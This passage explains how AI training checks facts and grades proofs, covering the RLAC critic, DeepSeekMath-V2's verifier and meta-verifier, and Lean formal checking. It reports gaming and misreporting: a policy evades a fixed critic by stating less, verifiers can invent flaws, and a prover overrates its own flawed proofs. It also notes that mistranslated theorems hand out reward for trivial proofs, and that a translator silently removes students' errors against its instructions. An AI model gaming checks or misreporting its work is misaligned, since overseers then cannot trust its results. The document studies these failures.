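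About a third of that model's claims still lacked support. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore to measure the results, although with different underlying models from those used in training. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which would have cost an estimated $4 each. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, but the checking alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors. The method also depends on what a web search can find, so it can't check a claim about a particular patient's scan or whether advice is wise.

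### Letting a critic choose the claim

Many of these checks confirm facts that the policy already gets right. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks by training a second model, the critic, to pick the claim most likely to be false. An external checker then tests only that claim. If it is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. If one of an answer's 25 claims is false, checking a random claim would miss it 96% of the time, but a good critic would pick it.

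They tested this on eight-sentence biographies, using FactScore, which measures the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supports.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Trained on checks of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Trained with the critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

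The critic scored slightly higher with 5.7 times fewer checks. The test covered only 50 people, so the reduction in checks is more impressive than the difference in accuracy.

Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B show that precision alone can mislead. When Wu and colleagues stopped updating the critic, the policy's FactScore was 0.825, higher than the 0.817 it reached with a critic that kept learning. But it gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6, because it had learned to avoid the fixed critic by stating less. When they replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the score fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Training the policy against a critic is therefore useful only if the checker's verdicts are accurate.

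For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted when the critic was fixed, but stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning.

Wu and colleagues specified how many sentences the policy should write, which limited its ability to avoid challenges by writing little. Without such an instruction, the reward would need another part to encourage coverage. The method also needs a source or program that can resolve each challenge, so there is no obvious way to apply it to a poem.

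### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

A web search can't settle whether one step of a proof follows from another. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training but returned to them in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that grades proofs without a reference solution. The outside information came from mathematicians, who scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. DeepSeek trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. For a correctly formatted critique, the reward was

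1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the critiques as well, trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. This may overstate the improvement, because the verifier was trained to raise that same rating.

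The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format and rewarded both:

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and q is the quality of its assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it identifies the flaw and gives itself 0, it can receive 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The design therefore rewards a model for admitting a flaw, but rewards it more for fixing the flaw.

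As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every critique that reported a problem. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these critiques, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. It reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

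For the hardest contest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It still couldn't solve the hardest olympiad problems, and repeating the assessment 64 times doesn't expose a flaw that the verifier can't detect.

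*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) develops the same idea. It trains a verifier with a meta-verification reward and accepts a proof only if all eight of the verifier's checks accept it. If each check had an independent 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each check also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, 34% of correct proofs would be rejected. On separate test proofs, the system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, which penalises both kinds of error, well ahead of GPT-5.5. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes two other successors. Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses separate agents to write, verify and revise proofs, and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a compact model, comes close to the best open models at writing proofs.

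Proofs suit this approach because a careful reader who knows mathematics can judge one from the problem and the text. A verifier could also catch the £24 answer about the pens, since the question gives the right price. It could not check an invented statistic this way, because nothing in the answer would show that the number was false.

### What a proof checker settles

Even a well-trained verifier makes mistakes, but proof assistants such as Lean remove most of this uncertainty. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions. Length, confidence and polish do not affect the result, so a policy can earn the reward only by producing a valid proof.

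Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the question. If the price of twelve pens at three for £2 is mistranslated as 12 × 2, Lean would still accept a proof that 12 × 2 = 24, even though the pens cost £8.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a more realistic example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (For real numbers, a compact set is closed and bounded.) One faulty translation leaves out the condition that the set has at least one point. This makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so a policy could never earn a reward for proving it. Another swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem then requires only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, rather than a single point where it is largest. Choosing the same point again proves this at once,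 so the policy would earn full reward for a trivial result.

Such errors are common when models do the translating. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested several systems on mathematical statements. Its own agent wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also counted as faithful. Across systems, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 points. A translation counted as faithful only if two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10, so the test relies on the kind of judge that formal checking was supposed to replace.

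*FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for translating a wrong step into a true formal statement, an error that is especially harmful in a reward. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows how this can happen. Experts found unfaithful results for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not process the statement as written, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's error even though the instructions said to preserve mistakes. A reward based on such translations would sometimes give credit for a flawed step, and the error rate across all steps understates how often this would happen on incorrect ones.

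Developers can avoid much of this by having people check the formal statements in advance and requiring the policy to write its proofs in Lean. That takes expert time, and searching for formal proofs can take a lot of computation, as it did when AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 olympiad. On the 2025 olympiad, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language. Both approaches work for olympiad problems because each problem has a precise statement. Lean can't check advice about a sprained ankle, because nobody has formally stated what makes such advice good.
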